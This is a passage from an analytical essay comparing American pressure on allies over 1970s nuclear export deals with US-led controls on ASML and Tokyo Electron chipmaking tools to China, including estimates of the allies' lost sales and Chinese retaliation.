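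This left France with the contract it had hoped others would end. It first offered Pakistan a modified process that would yield a mixed fuel instead of separated plutonium, but Pakistan refused. By late October 1977 the French foreign ministry had decided to stop the project, and the cancellation became public in August 1978. However, Sarkar notes that SGN is believed to have already handed over the blueprints.

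France therefore broke a signed contract for a sensitive plant, which West Germany never did. The bargains with Ford can't be the whole reason, because he had failed to get this concession from Giscard and had left office by then. Pakistan refused the modified process offered as a compromise, which gave France a better excuse to withdraw.

In the South Korean case, the United States spared the supplier embarrassment by getting the buyer to cancel the order. It can't do that with chipmaking tools because China does not rely on American soldiers or aid, so it has to put pressure on the suppliers.

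### The campaign against one machine

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV lithography machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* is the fullest account of what followed, and it relies on unnamed people familiar with the effort.

American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. At the time, the United States could require a licence for many foreign-made high-technology goods going to China if American components made up more than 25% of their value. According to one of Reuters' sources, the Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found that it fell below this threshold, so the rules gave the United States no direct way to stop the sale.

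The United States held at least four rounds of talks to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale of a $150 million chipmaking machine to China. Pentagon officials met their Dutch counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. A senior official raised it again on 18 July, while Rutte was visiting the White House, and the Americans gave Rutte a classified report on what might happen if China got the technology. The export licence had expired on 30 June with the machine still unshipped, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

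Fortune's *US widens chip controls leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) instead attributes the end of EUV sales to American rules imposed in 2019. Reuters' account, which credits diplomacy, is more convincing, because officials would not have needed to lobby Rutte if they had a rule that worked. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, also writes that Trump's first administration succeeded by pressing the Netherlands, in a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026).

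The Americans asked the Dutch for a single decision about one machine, raised it with Prime Minister Rutte and kept quiet in public. Pompeo spoke to reporters in The Hague about shared security interests and never mentioned chip equipment. Rutte could let a licence lapse without announcing a new policy or breaking a contract in public, while in Bonn in 1975 Schmidt had to defend an agreement that American and West German newspapers were following.

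There was also a vague threat behind the persuasion. In November 2019, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was considering lowering the 25% threshold. ASML's licence had already lapsed, but its new application was still pending, and the Dutch government could see that it might not remain free to decide.

### From a request to a rule

In October 2022 the United States imposed new export controls before asking its allies for cooperation. The rules restricted American toolmakers and barred American citizens and residents, whoever employed them, from helping advanced chip factories in China without a licence. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rules meant.

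Acting first gave the United States a commercial motive to press its allies. American firms had now lost sales and had strong reason to want Dutch and Japanese firms held to similar limits. Similarly, in the nuclear case, Westinghouse had already lost the Brazilian order because of American policy.

Joe Biden received the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, at the White House on 13 January 2023 and Rutte on 17 January. The three governments reached their understanding at the end of the month. Officials in Tokyo and The Hague had less reason to think that the president did not care than officials in Bonn had in 1975, when Ford met Schmidt three times and the subject of Brazil did not come up.

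The Dutch rules of 2023 left out ASML's older immersion DUV machines. In October that year, the United States claimed control over two of these models, the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i. For machines going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, the Commerce Department cut the threshold for American content from 25% to zero, so a single American component was enough to require an American licence.

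The rule did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. The Netherlands did this in September 2024, and ASML could then apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences.

Between those two steps, Fortune reports, the Biden administration was urging the Dutch in the spring of 2024 to stop firms from servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese factories had bought before the Dutch controls began. These machines need spare parts and regular adjustment, so ending service would gradually deprive the buyers of some of what they had paid for. The nuclear suppliers of the 1970s had agreed that their decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, whereas the American request covered sales already completed.

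The biggest extension came on 2 December 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes it as an expansion of American jurisdiction over foreign-made goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools, but not South Korea, which also makes such tools.

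A day later The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a memorandum from a Washington consultancy, described the exemptions as one side of an exchange in which Japan and the Netherlands were expected to announce related controls within days or weeks. The Dutch controls on measuring and inspection tools followed in April 2025.

### Why an exemption is also a threat

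An ally with an exemption is better off than an ally without one, but the United States wrote the rule that made the exemption necessary. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this changes an ally's choice.

Suppose an ally's toolmakers earn 10 a year in China, including 3 from sales Washington wants to stop. If the ally adopts its own controls, its firms lose the 3 and keep 7. Now suppose Washington writes a rule that covers those firms unless the ally adopts matching controls. If the ally refuses, Washington blocks the 3 anyway, and its licensing process costs the firms another 1 through delays and lost orders for other machines.

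| What the ally's firms earn | Ally refuses | Ally adopts controls |
|---|---|---|
| No American rule | 10 | 7 |
| American rule with an exemption | 6 | 7 |

The ally earns 7 if it adopts controls, with or without the rule. The rule reduces what it earns by refusing from 10 to 6, so adopting controls now gains it 1 instead of losing it 3. The United States has changed the ally's decision without paying it anything.

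The ally keeps some independence that the numbers don't measure. Its own officials decide on each licence, in their own language and under their own law, and they can be more lenient than American officials would be. Its government can also tell parliament that the policy is national. This is not trivial, given how much French and German officials did in the 1970s to avoid looking obedient.

But Washington can end the exemption whenever it wants. The Bureau of Industry and Security can add a machine to the rule or take a country off the list, then offer the exemption again in return for new controls. The bill before Congress in 2026 would do the same, with a deadline. Moolenaar's April 2026 letter concerns another ASML model, the NXT:1965i, which he wants the Dutch to control at least as strictly as the NXT:1980i.

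This is also the method's weakness. An ally adopts controls because it expects to be left alone afterwards. If every concession brings a new demand, the 7 in the table begins to look too high, and refusing looks more reasonable. The method also assumes that firms will obey the American rule, but in the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline, European governments told their firms to ignore such a rule.

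### Fuel and troops, parts and technology

The United States in some ways had much more leverage over its allies in the 1970s than in 2023. It supplied most of the enriched uranium for West European reactors, and its soldiers defended West Germany. In 2023 it could claim jurisdiction over certain exports because they relied on American components and tools. Yet this weaker leverage worked more reliably on the allies, because Washington could use it without doing itself much harm.

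| Lever | What using it would do to the ally | What it would cost Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off reactor fuel | Shut down power stations | A crisis in NATO, and customers lost to other suppliers |
| Withdrawing troops from West Germany | Weaken its defence | A weaker position against the Soviet Union |
| Vetoing a West Berlin export | Lose one order | Bad publicity about the occupation |
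| Blocking a chipmaking tool for China | Lose sales to certain factories | Resentment, and a reason for allies to avoid American parts |
| Cutting ASML off from American parts | Halt much of its production | Fewer machines for American chipmakers |

Cutting off fuel would have punished the whole country for the behaviour of one export industry. Sonnenfeldt could foresee the result, and presumably Schmidt could too. Schmidt sent the blueprints despite Christopher's warning, correctly judging that Carter would not wreck the alliance over them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 was meant to make the threat automatic by providing for fuel supplies to stop unless other governments renegotiated their agreements with the United States. Hilfrich finds that Carter applied it leniently.

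The foreign direct product rule can block the sale of a particular machine to a particular factory. Since this would not affect the ally's electricity supply or defence, Washington could plausibly do it as a routine measure. Washington could also make a much larger threat, to withhold the light source from San Diego that ASML needs to build its EUV machines. This would be the chip industry's equivalent of cutting off reactor fuel, but it would also hurt Intel and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, because both need those machines.

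Both kinds of leverage can weaken over time. Europeans built their own enrichment plants partly because they no longer trusted American supply. Toolmakers could likewise replace American components, which already made up less than a quarter of the value of an EUV machine in the Commerce Department's audit. The December 2024 rule makes this harder because a toolmaker would also need chips from a factory that uses no American tools, and few, if any, such factories exist outside China.

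Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada and the Soviet Union, as well as the United States, objected to West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil, and some of them could withhold things West Germany needed. In the chip-tool talks, the pressure came overwhelmingly from Washington. That made the demands easier to coordinate, but a Dutch minister could not present them as the common view of the Netherlands' neighbours.

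### What The Hague and Tokyo were offered

Sarkar's explanation predicts fairly well which countries would be rewarded. The Netherlands and Japan both depend on American protection and already belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement. In those respects they resemble West Germany, so they should have received few rewards. As far as anyone outside the talks can tell, they did receive few, and nothing comparable to the French computer has come to light. Rutte got an intelligence report in 2019, and in 2024 both countries got relief from a rule the United States had just written.

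Japan is the more doubtful case. In July 2022 Tokyo and Washington agreed to work together on advanced chips, and that December, a few weeks before the January understanding, IBM agreed to help Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, develop 2-nanometre chips. Officials may have linked this cooperation to the understanding, as Kissinger linked the computer to reprocessing plants. But the only evidence so far is the timing, and both governments had good reasons to cooperate on chips whatever Japan did about exports.

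Rewards are less useful for predicting which allies would give way. In the 1970s West Germany received few rewards, resisted longest and gave up least. The Netherlands and Japan also received few, yet both agreed to new controls in January 2023, and the Dutch later extended theirs. If rewards were the deciding factor, both should have resisted more, as West Germany did.

Sarkar's third reason, the structure of the industry, is part of the answer. She argues that French state control made bargains easier to enforce than they were with West Germany's many firms. ASML is a private company, but it is the only Dutch maker of lithography machines, which are expensive and can't leave the country unnoticed. A Dutch minister can therefore control the trade by licensing one firm, without owning it. Japan has more toolmakers, but it too is dealing with a small number of large companies selling very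 visible products. Both governments have an easier job than a German official who tried to track every compressor.

The American rule itself probably explains the rest. Ford needed something to offer Giscard because he had no good way, short of wrecking the alliance, to stop a French company from selling a French plant. By October 2022 Washington had shown that it would act without its allies, and a year later it claimed control over particular Dutch machines. An ally that expected to lose a sale anyway didn't need much of a reward for giving it up.

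## What the allies lost in sales

An ally's loss is the sales its firms would have made without the limit, minus the sales they still made to the restricted buyers and any extra sales they made elsewhere with the freed capacity. This is smaller than the contract value or market size that ministers and newspapers usually cite.

Suppose a firm would have sold machines worth 10 a year to a restricted country. It still sells 6 there, because the limit covers only some models, and it sells another 3 to customers who had been waiting. The firm has lost 1 in sales, though press reports would probably say 10 was at stake.

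Every estimate of lost sales depends on a guess about what firms would have sold without the restrictions. A firm can replace a lost order by selling to someone else only if it has a waiting list, because otherwise it would have served that customer anyway. West Germany's reactor builder was short of work in 1977, while ASML now has more orders than it can fill.

### What the Brazilian contract was worth

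Bandarra puts the agreement with Brazil at about DM 12 billion and repeats the description of it as the "largest single export in German history". Over the agreement's 15 years, that averages about DM 800 million a year, or about 0.3% of West Germany's 1976 exports of roughly DM 250 billion.

Much of the DM 12 billion depended on reactors that Brazil might never order. *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all* (Gall, 1976) valued the reactors at $2 billion to $8 billion, because Brazil could buy anywhere from two to eight. Brazil ordered two, and the first did not start up until 2000.

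West Germany also paid for part of the sale. Five banks lent $1 billion for the first two power stations at below-market rates, and the West German government took on all the financial risk. A state development bank provided half of the money at 7.25%. If a commercial lender would have charged 9 or 10%, the state bank gave up $9–14 million in interest in the first full year. The government also paid 80% of the cost of sending German geologists to look for uranium in Brazil.

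Selling early plants at a loss was normal in the reactor business. Gall quotes a consultants' study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which found that sellers more or less openly admitted to pricing many of them below cost. West Germany had won a reactor order from Argentina with a five-year interest-free loan. France had sold a reactor to Spain by lending 90% of the price and promising to represent Spanish interests in the Common Market. Sellers hoped to make the money back on later orders, so losing an early order could cost them less than its price, or even save them money.

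The contract also offered West Germany benefits beyond its price. Brazil's state nuclear company was going to pay to scale up the jet nozzle, West Germany's experimental enrichment process, from a pilot plant to an industrial one. West Germany, which had no uranium of its own, would also get access to any uranium the geologists found.

### What the CIA expected West Germany to lose

The best contemporary estimates are in the CIA's *The FRG-Brazil Nuclear Sale* (1977), a memorandum for the White House dated 4 April, when Jimmy Carter and Helmut Schmidt were still arguing about the deal. The eight reactors in the deal were half of all the foreign orders the West German nuclear industry had received since its first in 1968. If the whole contract fell through, the industry could lose 20,000 jobs, and related industries perhaps many more.

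Gall reports 13,000 jobs at Kraftwerk Union (KWU), which built the reactors, and says some 300 firms were expected to get contracts. The CIA's job figure is compatible with Gall's because it covers the whole nuclear industry. About a million West Germans were out of work at the time, so another 20,000 would have raised the unemployment rate from 4.4% to about 4.5%. The effect would have been barely noticeable nationally, but certainly noticeable in the towns where KWU had its factories.

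The CIA also estimated that KWU had to sell six or seven reactors a year, at home or abroad, to make a profit. Brazil's order of eight reactors over 15 years came to about one every two years, or 8% of what KWU needed. The order was huge compared with KWU's other exports, but it could not have kept the company going for long without orders at home, where the market was shrinking.

The United States objected to the enrichment and reprocessing plants in West Germany's deal with Brazil, not the reactors. The CIA thought West Germany's commercial loss would be "marginal" if Brazil gave up those plants but still bought the eight reactors.

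The CIA expected that if West Germany withdrew the sensitive plants on its own, there would be very strong pressure in Brazil to cancel the rest of the deal, including the reactors. Brazil would blame the United States for the decision but had few ways to hurt it. It could, however, punish West Germany immediately and probably find another reactor supplier.

The CIA did not price the sensitive plants separately, but suppose they made up roughly 10% of the package, or DM 80 million a year, and the reactors made up the other DM 720 million. If there was no chance that Brazil would cancel the reactors, giving up the plants would cost West Germany DM 80 million a year. With a one-in-four chance of cancellation, the expected cost was 80 + 0.25 × 720, or DM 260 million a year. With an even chance, it was DM 440 million. In both of these cases, most of the expected loss came from the possibility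 that Brazil would cancel the reactors. The CIA thought Bonn preferred that Brazil back down first, and this risk was a good commercial reason for that preference.

Brazil could also have retaliated against other German firms. It bought only 1% of West Germany's exports, but those sales were worth about DM 2.5 billion a year, three times the yearly value of the nuclear agreement. The trade was also growing nearly twice as fast as German exports overall. If Brazil had moved a tenth of its orders to other countries, West Germany would have lost DM 250 million a year. West German officials also worried about their country's reputation as a reliable business partner.

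West Germany avoided all of these costs. Its policy of June 1977 did not affect the Brazilian contract and ruled out only new sales of reprocessing plants. Iran was the most likely customer, and the revolution of 1979 would probably have ended that sale anyway, so the policy may have cost nothing. As a high estimate, if West Germany would otherwise have sold one more set of sensitive plants every 15 years, each worth 15% of the Brazilian package, the policy cost it DM 120 million a year.

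Even this leaves out reactors that German firms might have sold by offering a reprocessing plant as an extra. But France had announced the same policy six months earlier, and American firms could not legally make such offers, so KWU's main competitors had no advantage. Sarkar reports that West Germany's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 7.5% in 1965–69 to 20% in 1975–79, and France's from 5.5% to 18%. Both industries were gaining on their American competitors, but some of those sales came before the new policies, so the figures don't prove that restraint was harmless.

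### France gave up small plants and kept selling reactors

France lost two actual orders, from South Korea and Pakistan. Newspapers at the time commonly put the price of the Pakistani plant at about $150 million. The South Korean plant was smaller, and $50 million is a generous estimate of its price. If building both would have taken five years, France lost at most $40 million a year. If Pakistan had already paid for half of the work when France cancelled, and the South Korean order was worth very little, the loss was nearer $15 million a year.

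French exports were then worth around $60 billion a year, so the loss was between 0.03% and 0.07% of exports. On Gall's figures, a large reactor cost about $1 billion, so a single reactor order was worth several times as much as both reprocessing plants. France sold two reactors to South Africa in 1976. It later sold two to South Korea, so it did not lose South Korea as a customer by giving up the reprocessing plant.

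The French government had reason to fear that it would have to compensate its nuclear industry for a broken contract. Sarkar notes that a Canadian company had sued its government over a contract it lost in India.

France also made up for some of the loss by reprocessing foreign fuel at home, as its officials had planned. In the late 1970s, utilities in Japan, West Germany and elsewhere signed contracts that paid for a large new reprocessing plant at La Hague in Normandy. These were mostly not the customers France had turned away, so only part of this income should be counted against the lost sales. Even so, France may well have earned more from reprocessing than it lost in sales.

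### Why China bought more from ASML after the limits

ASML's sales to China rose after the limits, both in euros and as a share of its business. The company reports two totals, which people often mix up. System sales cover only machines, while total sales also include servicing, spare parts and upgrades.

| Year | Total sales | System sales | China's share of system sales | China's share of total sales |
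|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €21.2 billion | €15.4 billion | 14% | 14% |
| 2023 | €27.6 billion | €21.9 billion | 29% | 26% |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | €21.8 billion | 41% | 36% |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | €24.5 billion | 33% | About 30% (estimate) |
| 2026 | €44–45 billion (forecast) | | | About 20% (forecast) |

The sales totals for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, and China's shares of system sales for those years come from ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. The 33% for 2025 is a share of system sales, as TrendForce reports, citing ASML's presentation, although Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) describes it as a share of total sales.

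China's share of ASML's total sales in 2025 has to be estimated. In 2024 China bought about €10.2 billion from ASML, of which about €8.9 billion was machines and the remaining €1.3 billion was servicing and upgrades. If servicing and upgrades grew by 26% in 2025, as ASML's service business did overall, China's total was about €9.7 billion.

ASML's machine sales to China quadrupled from about €2.2 billion in 2022 to €8.9 billion in 2024, while the Netherlands announced, introduced and extended its export limits. In the third quarter of 2024, China accounted for 47% of system sales, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*.

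Part of the increase came from old orders. In 2021 and 2022 Chinese chipmakers ordered far more machines than ASML could deliver. When customers in other countries postponed their orders in 2023, ASML had the capacity to fill the Chinese ones.

Chinese chipmakers also had time to stockpile. Eleven months passed between the American rules of October 2022 and the start of Dutch licensing in September 2023, and buyers could see which machines they might lose next. Stockpiling makes the effect of a limit hard to judge from yearly sales. For example, a buyer that normally takes 10 machines a year might learn that a limit will start in year three, and so buy 16 in each of the first two years and 4 in each of the next two. It would still buy 40 machines over the four years, but sales would be 60% above normal in year one and 60% below normal in year three.

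The limits also left a lot for China to buy. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, ASML could still sell China the NXT:1980Di, an older immersion machine, in late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* attributes the record sales to Chinese industrial policy and a boom in factories that make less advanced chips. These factories need many lithography machines but not the newest ones.

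How much of the buying was stockpiling rather than ordinary demand is disputed. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, dismissed concerns about stockpiling in October 2025, according to Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge*. He had an incentive to do so, because investors don't want to hear that customers have already bought what they will need next year.

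Later events partly support him. In the same month, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, predicted that sales to China would "decline significantly" in 2026, as Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025) reported. By January the company expected China to provide about 20% of total sales of €34–39 billion, or €6.8–7.8 billion. It still expects about 20%, but its forecast for total sales has risen so much that China's share would be about €9 billion. That is less than 10% below the estimate for 2025 given above. If Chinese chipmakers had mostly been stockpiling, their purchases should have fallen further by now.

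ASML has underestimated Chinese demand before. In July 2025 it expected China to make up around 25% of that year's sales, but the actual share was well above this, according to Caixin Global.

### What the limits cost ASML

ASML's sales to China rose, but they might have risen more without the limits. In January 2024, the company expected the Dutch and American rules to affect 10 to 15% of its machine sales in China that year. The affected sales would come to about €0.6 billion at 10% of its 2023 machine sales to China (€6.4 billion), and about €1.3 billion at 15% of its 2024 sales (€8.9 billion).

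ASML could offer some of those machines to other customers, though perhaps not many at first. According to its report on 2025, demand for less advanced chipmaking remained weak outside China. If ASML found other buyers for half of the machines in the low estimate and for none in the high one, it lost between €0.3 billion and €1.3 billion in 2024, or 1 to 5% of its total sales. The Netherlands exports goods worth roughly €700 billion a year, so the loss was under 0.2% of Dutch goods exports. Much of that total is foreign goods passing through Dutch ports, and excluding them would raise the share towards 0.4%.

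These figures cover only the immersion DUV limits and the American rules. EUV machines, which China has never received, could add more. If China would have bought five to ten a year at about €200 million each, those sales would have totalled €1–2 billion a year. In the years just after the Dutch let ASML's licence lapse in 2019, ASML was struggling to make enough EUV machines for its other customers, so each one that didn't go to SMIC went to a company like TSMC, and the loss was close to zero. ASML recorded sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024, and by then it might have been able to make several more for China. If so, and if the high estimate for immersion machines is also right, the total loss reached €3.3 billion, or 12% of sales. That would be the most expensive act of restraint in either period, but it depends on several assumptions that all raise the estimate.

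### What the limits cost Tokyo Electron

Tokyo Electron's sales followed a similar pattern, though its figures aren't exactly comparable with ASML's because they cover all its sales and a financial year ending in March. China accounted for roughly a quarter of sales in the year to March 2023. The share rose to over two-fifths in the year to March 2024, when Japanese licensing began, and stayed near that level the following year. Over those two years, annual sales to China rose from about ¥0.5 trillion to about ¥1 trillion.

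If the limits affected 10 to 15% of Tokyo Electron's Chinese sales, the share ASML expected for its own, the company would lose ¥100–150 billion a year. If it found other customers for half of those sales, the low estimate would fall to ¥50 billion. The full range is therefore 2 to 6% of the company's sales, and 0.05 to 0.14% of Japan's exports. But the 10 to 15% is ASML's figure and could be off by a factor of two for Tokyo Electron, and Japan's other toolmakers will have lost sales too.

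The size of Japan's loss also depends on the baseline. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam Research and Applied Materials, which the United States restricted in October 2022, and could have taken some of their Chinese business if Japan had done nothing. Japan's loss was therefore larger than these figures suggest when compared with a world in which only the Americans restricted sales. It was smaller when compared with a world without any limits, because Japanese firms still gained wherever their own rules were looser than the American ones. The choice of baseline matters less for ASML's estimate because ASML had no American competitor in lithography.

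### The losses side by side

The table uses the same method for each case. For West Germany, the share of the firm's sales is based on the six or seven reactors a year that KWU needed to sell, valued at about DM 1.4 billion each. For France, it is based on reactor exports, assuming one sale of $1 billion a year.

| Case | Loss per year | Share of firm's sales | Share of national exports |
|---|---|---|---|
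| West Germany, policy of June 1977 | DM 0–120 million | 0–1.4% | 0–0.05% |
| West Germany, if Brazil had cancelled everything | DM 800 million | About 9% | 0.3% |
| France, both reprocessing plants | $15–40 million | 1.5–4% | 0.03–0.07% |
| Netherlands, without EUV, 2024 | €0.3–1.3 billion | 1–5% | 0.04–0.2% |
| Netherlands, with EUV, 2024 | €0.3–3.3 billion | 1–12% | 0.04–0.5% |
| Japan, Tokyo Electron only | ¥50–150 billion | 2–6% | 0.05–0.14% |

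The ranges are wide and measure sales, not profit, but some of the differences are large enough to hold even if the estimates are well off. The Dutch probably gave up more than West Germany did, relative to both the firm's sales and the country's exports. West Germany risked much more than it lost, and it avoided the larger loss by keeping the contract that Washington most wanted it to change.

### Chinese countermeasures and home-made machines

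China can harm the allies in ways that don't show up in a toolmaker's accounts. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its list of restricted machines, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium. Beijing cited national security and did not call the measure retaliation, but most people noticed the timing. In December 2024, a day after the biggest extension of the American rules, China banned sales of both metals to the United States.

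The markets for these metals are worth only hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so higher prices cost the allies little. A long interruption would cost more, because a factory that can't get a few kilograms of gallium may be unable to make a much more valuable product.

China has also acted against individual firms. In May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. In October 2025 it blocked exports from the Chinese factory of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government took control of the company. European carmakers soon began to run short of simple chips. The dispute was over how Nexperia's owner was running the company, so its cost should not be counted as a cost of the chip-tool limits. But it showed the Dutch government that China could hurt industries unrelated to the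 original dispute.

If retaliation disrupted just 1% of the Netherlands' €73 billion trade with China, the cost would be about €0.7 billion a year, as much as ASML probably lost from the immersion limits in 2024. West Germany faced the same risk in 1977, when its ordinary trade with Brazil was worth more than the nuclear agreement. Brazil only threatened to retaliate, however, whereas China has used its export controls several times.

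The other indirect cost is that limits encourage Chinese firms to build their own machines. Dassen said in October 2026 that the American bill now before Congress would speed this up (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, *Global Times*). Fouquet appears to disagree. He says Chinese lithography makers are no threat to ASML because they have made little progress and lack the motivation (Caixin, 2026, *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单*).

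The two statements can both be true. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy a reliable ASML machine has little reason to struggle with an unproven Chinese one, but a ban would give it a reason. That argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling. Investors seem less relaxed than Fouquet. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) describes sharp falls in equipment makers' shares in July, after rumours of a Chinese advance in DUV lithography.

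Chinese substitutes hurt a foreign supplier mainly by replacing tools it is still allowed to sell. ASML has already lost the sales that the Dutch government forbids, but China still spends roughly €9 billion a year with the company. If Chinese machines took a tenth of that, ASML would lose €0.9 billion, about as much as it lost to the limits on immersion tools. It could lose more later if Chinese toolmakers started to export.

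### What a wider ban on immersion machines would cost

The same method gives a rough estimate of what ASML would lose if it could no longer sell immersion DUV machines to China, as the bill in Congress proposes. The upper limit is ASML's total sales to China, about €9 billion in 2026, which include servicing and simpler machines that don't use immersion. Assuming immersion machines account for half of that total, ASML would lose €4.5 billion a year, or 60 machines at about €75 million each.

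How much of this ASML would actually lose depends on its other customers. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and planned to add 30% in 2027, which would bring it to about 169. The results for 2027 would then look like this:

| Machines wanted by buyers outside China | Sales without a ban | Sales with a ban | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 169 or more | 169 | 169 | Nothing |
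| 140 | 169 | 140 | 29 machines, or €2.2 billion |
| 109 | 169 | 109 | 60 machines, or €4.5 billion |

The first row looks possible at the moment. Euronews' *ASML posts record €11.7 billion in sales* (2026) reports that the company can't keep up with demand from the AI boom. According to Huxiu, ASML's management expects the shortage to last through 2027 and 2028. Huxiu also reports that ASML's contract liabilities, which are mostly payments for machines it hasn't delivered yet, rose from €3.4 billion to €9.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who pay that far ahead would presumably take the machines that China couldn't buy.

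But the shortage covers all of ASML's customers, including the Chinese ones, and much of it is for EUV. ASML could be unable to meet total demand for immersion machines and still have too few buyers without China. It is also considering another 30% increase in 2028, to about 220 machines a year. A ban that costs ASML almost nothing in 2027 could be expensive in 2029 if the AI boom slowed after that expansion, because the company would have more capacity, fewer customers and no Chinese market to fall back on.

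A ban that also covered servicing would add to the loss. ASML's Chinese customers probably spend about €1.5 billion a year on servicing and upgrades. The company can sell a new machine to Taiwan instead of Shanghai, but it has no other buyer for repairs to a machine already in Shanghai. Adding lost servicing to €4.5 billion of lost machine sales would bring the worst case to about €6 billion a year. That is 13% of ASML's expected sales for 2026 and nearly 0.9% of Dutch goods exports, well above anything in the earlier table.

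The stock market offers a very crude check on these figures. *ASML stock tumbles as US bill threatens China chip tool sales* (Kumar, 2026) reported that ASML's shares fell 2.6% on 7 April 2026, the Tuesday after members of the House introduced the bill. If investors thought the bill had a one-in-four chance of becoming law, a fall of that size implies that they expected the law to reduce the company's value by about a tenth, which is inside the range above. But ASML's shares also fell 3.9% on the day in October when it announced record sales, because chip shares were falling generally, so a drop of 2.6% may mean very little.

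### Did anyone give up much?

No ally in either period gave up much relative to the size of its national economy. Even the high estimates of what the limits have cost so far come to half a per cent of exports or less, and most of them are far lower. France may have gained from its policy, and ASML has set sales records under the Dutch one.

The losses are small partly because of how governments drew the limits. West Germany exempted its only large contract. The Dutch restricted the newest immersion machines first and left the older models, which China was buying in large numbers, for later. Because these governments chose limits that would lose them little, the figures don't show how much they would have been willing to lose. The closest thing to a test came in 1977, when Schmidt refused a request from Washington that might have cost DM 800 million a year.

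One company can also matter more to a country than national averages show. ASML's total sales are equal to nearly 5% of Dutch goods exports, so its losses would concern a Dutch minister as losses to a noticeable part of the economy. The Brazilian contract was never that important to West Germany, even at its full DM 12 billion. If Congress passes the wider ban and the AI boom fades, the Netherlands would face a bigger loss, relative to its exports, than the one Schmidt refused to risk.

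## Allied resentment, from Bonn in 1977 to The Hague in 2026

In April 1978 Helmut Schmidt told the American ambassador that probably no West German chancellor had been as closely tied to the United States as he was, but that hardly any period had brought so many irritations. By then he had kept the Brazilian contract and given up only future sales of reprocessing plants. Hilfrich, who quotes the remark, finds it self-serving. He also thinks the dispute over the Brazilian deal, the first big one between Schmidt and Jimmy Carter, set the tone for the later ones.

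An ally can be very angry even if it loses very little. The Dutch have probably lost more, but they complained fairly mildly until 2026.

### What Bonn complained of

The most common complaint was about trade. American export policy had cost Westinghouse the Brazilian order, and many West Germans suspected that Washington wanted to win it back. Foreign minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher raised this suspicion with his Brazilian counterpart when they signed the agreement in June 1975. German companies were speculating about Carter's "concealed interests" before he took office.

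Schmidt told Italy's prime minister, Giulio Andreotti, that Carter had idealistic motives but large parts of American industry, politics and the unions had commercial ones. According to the CIA, many West Germans had at first taken the American objections for a "sanctimonious facade", but by April 1977 most officials accepted that the moral concern was genuine. This did little to reassure them, because they expected Carter to bring the same outlook to arms control and to troop reductions in central Europe, where West Germany had more at stake than a reactor order.

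In March 1977 Schmidt gave the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, figures for the jobs that the nuclear industry would lose, and said this was "extraordinarily important" to him personally. Peter Hermes, who had negotiated the deal, pointed out that the home market accounted for only 40% of the industry's business.

West German officials also made a legal case. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised members civilian nuclear trade, and Hilfrich says this promise was West Germany's main reason for signing the treaty and forgoing nuclear weapons. American officials could not deny that the sale was legal. Joseph Nye of the State Department told the Germans in February 1977 that the treaty was no longer enough, and that all suppliers should stop exporting the technology until they had studied the problem. This must have looked to the West German government like a change of terms.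 Genscher applied the same principle to the Brazilian contract and told Carter "pacta sunt servanda", Latin for "agreements must be kept".

Genscher also called the American policy "technological colonialism". He and Hermes argued that developing countries would feel discriminated against. Hermes told the Soviet ambassador that these countries couldn't understand why nuclear powers that had not disarmed as the treaty required should deny them civilian technology. West Germany wanted developing countries to take part in future talks on export rules. Jessica Tuchman, who worked on proliferation in Carter's National Security Council, thought the suggestion was an attempt to weaken the rules. Warren Christopher of the State Department replied that the United States would accept discrimination if it prevented a nuclear catastrophe.

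Brazil's leaders were making much the same complaint themselves, so Genscher wasn't inventing it, though he plainly had a contract to protect.

### How a trade dispute became one of prestige

By March 1977 Bonn and Washington could not settle their dispute over Bonn's agreement with Brazil by compromise, as governments usually can in trade disputes. Hilfrich blames the negotiating tactics of both governments. Each had staked its credibility on its own reading of the agreement.

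Compromise became harder once American newspapers reported on Schmidt's confidential talks with Walter Mondale, because any change to the deal would then have looked like obedience to Washington. On 30 March he announced that the sale would go ahead. Even the opposition Christian Democrats, traditionally the most pro-American party, had been urging him to resist, so he could expect them to attack him if he backed down. Genscher had signed the agreement himself. The CIA judged that Brazil's leaders cared above all about not being seen to yield.

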